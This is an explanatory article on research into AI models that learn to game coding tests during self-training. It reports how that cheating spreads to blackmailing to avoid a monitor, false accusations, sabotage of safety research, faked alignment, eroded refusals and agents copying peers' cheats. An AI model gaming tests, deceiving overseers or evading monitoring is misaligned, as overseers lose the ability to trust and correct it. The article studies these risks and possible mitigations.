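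The most likely explanation is the reasoning the model wrote before the code. In half of the training examples, the model mentioned the test cases, and in 32% it stated an intention to pass them. In one, it considered adding a workaround for the incorrect test but then wrote a correct program. Training reinforced both the correct answer and the habit of considering the workaround.

The earlier formula for kept trajectories also helps to explain the result. With the extra instruction $p$ added, it becomes

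$$q(\tau\mid x)=\frac{\pi(\tau\mid x,p)\,f(x,\tau)}{Z(x,p)}$$

and training moves the model without the instruction towards this distribution. The filter $f$ removes the cheats, but the instruction's other effects remain. A model that reproduced $q$ exactly would think about the tests more and never cheat. A model that has learned from only 146 examples can pick up the first habit without fully learning the second.

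The same data made GPT-4o cheat more but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini cheat less, because those two already cheated often and the honest endings apparently outweighed the suspicious reasoning. For every model, though, leaving out the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. The researchers tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they did not test the explanation directly by training on the programs without the reasoning. They also say this process is almost certainly not why frontier models cheat today.

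In self-training, developers often add instructions to get better attempts and then remove them before training. Lee and colleagues did this to teach a model to form teams. If the instructions also encourage something unwanted, such as passing by any means, the model can learn that too.

Traits can also spread between models without any visible sign in the training data, which researchers call subliminal learning. In the best-known example, a model that liked owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to like owls too. The effect generally requires both models to share the same base model, so *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* tested for it by training other models on the same data. Cheating still increased relative to training with the instruction, so subliminal learning cannot be the whole explanation. It may have contributed for GPT-4o-mini,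 where cheating increased the most.

Self-training always meets the shared-model condition for subliminal learning. This could matter when a developer restarts from the base model in each round to protect its other skills. If the latest model has learned to cheat, training on even its honest trajectories might pass some of that tendency to the base model. The experiments on subliminal learning did not test repeated rounds of agent training, so this is only a possibility.

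### From cheating to other misconduct

Learning to cheat can also change how a model behaves outside its training tasks. Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and gave it hints about how to cheat. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time.

The researchers then put the models in invented situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to block a system that would monitor it. In another, it could expand its own role by falsely accusing a colleague of breaking the law. Misconduct increased as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to.

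Jose and Stastny set out to replicate an earlier Anthropic study, which found that models trained to cheat went on to sabotage safety research and fake agreement with their developers' aims.

Cheating doesn't always have such broad effects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained to cheat on real coding problems scored zero on their main test for malicious answers, though it did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. They also trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and deliberately bad answers. Broad misconduct appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. These mixtures used wrong advice and insecure code instead of cheating, so the thresholds may not carry over. Still, the results suggest that a small amount of bad data is less dangerous than a shortcut that has become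 common over many rounds of training.

The damage was also easy to reduce in that study. Training the misbehaving model on 120 examples of secure code lowered its misconduct score to 0.1%. In a wider set of tests, some behaviours did not fully return to normal, and the researchers warn that other kinds of misconduct may be harder to reverse.

Changing the training prompt can prevent some of the spread. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable, then removes that statement when the model is in use. Jose and Stastny found that models trained this way still learned to cheat, but their misconduct scores were close to those of models that never learned to cheat. This fits the earlier result, because a model that cheats with permission is less likely to learn that it should cheat without permission. Jose and Stastny also mention another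 replication in which the prompts had no measurable benefit.

They tried to achieve the same thing in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as useful and acceptable. The model expressed this view when questioned, even under pressure, but later reinforcement learning led to worse misconduct than it did without the documents. Individual runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 with the documents and 0.25 to 0.36 without them, where higher is worse. The model's stated view of cheating therefore did not reliably predict how training would affect it.

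Some researchers fear much larger consequences. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In a November lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he warned of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026), part of the worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

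Cheating on tests may not be a sign of something so serious. Khalifa and colleagues argue that it requires no hidden aim, only a loophole that training rewards. Gray Swan's lowest cheating rates also suggest that developers can reduce it greatly, although a low rate could partly reflect cheats that are harder to detect. If progress is roughly linear, as Lambert forecasts, developers would have more time to improve the checks. The experiments on misconduct support part of each view. Cheating can lead to sabotage and deception in tests, but the strongest results come from models that cheated in nearly every attempt.

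### Refusals and caution

An agent can also become less safe without learning to cheat. Suppose it stops to ask permission before a risky action in 20% of its attempts. Because nobody answers, those attempts pass the filter only 30% of the time, while the others pass 60% of the time. Even with the filter working as designed, one round of filtering and training would reduce the share of attempts that ask permission to 11%, and three rounds would reduce it to 3%.

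This training can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Ordinary training tasks contain no such requests, so successful trajectories nearly always show an agent doing what it was asked.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, compared models before and after three kinds of training on tasks the systems generated or chose for themselves:

- Absolute-Zero has one model invent coding problems and learn to solve them through reinforcement learning.
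- AgentGen fine-tunes a model on trajectories from automatically generated planning tasks.
- SEAgent trains a desktop agent on increasingly difficult tasks, based on its recent failures. It also uses reinforcement learning.

Every Absolute-Zero and AgentGen model became less safe on the researchers' benchmarks, which include harmful requests and risky situations for agents. When the researchers repeated Absolute-Zero's training and tested the model every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. Before training, SEAgent's model had refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. Afterwards, it followed such instructions and no longer avoided the websites.

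The decline occurred even when the training data contained nothing harmful, so removing unsafe trajectories would not have prevented it. However, some of the Absolute-Zero models started as base models, without their developer's usual safety training, so those results are weaker evidence of how a finished assistant would change.

None of the three methods is plain filtered self-training, but ordinary fine-tuning would probably weaken refusals too. AgentGen is the closest to it, and its model got worse. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless instructions made models refuse fewer harmful requests, so training on human data is not automatically safer in this respect. An agent's own outputs might do less damage per round, because the model already assigns them high probability, but a developer may run many rounds. A fair comparison would use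 the same model, tasks and amount of training.

The paper's most striking figures come from a coding agent, based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, that stores past experience as text while its weights stay fixed. The agent summarized strategies from three rounds of bug fixing. With those summaries in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%. These figures show that stored experience can make an agent less cautious, but they don't measure the effect of self-training.

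Memory can also change an agent's behavior suddenly. In one simulation, a customer service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Within ten rounds, it had begun to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) found that agents also copy cheats from a shared record. After seeing a teammate's cheat, 94% of agents cheated if it had been accepted, and 34% did so if an AI reviewer had rejected it. Deleting such records can stop agents from copying them, but a habit learned through training remains in the weights.

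Adding safety training after self-training raised one Absolute-Zero model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Shao and colleagues did not test mixing safety examples into every round, which might prevent the decline. Those examples would need a separate check that counts a justified refusal or a request for permission as a success, since the ordinary filter could discard these responses as failures. They would also need to include similar but harmless requests, or the agent might learn to refuse too often.

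Because the decline from training was gradual, a developer could also test the agent's refusals and its behavior in risky situations after every round, and return to an earlier version if the results worsened. This requires far fewer human judgments than reviewing the training data because the same test can be reused, but it protects only the habits that someone thought to test.
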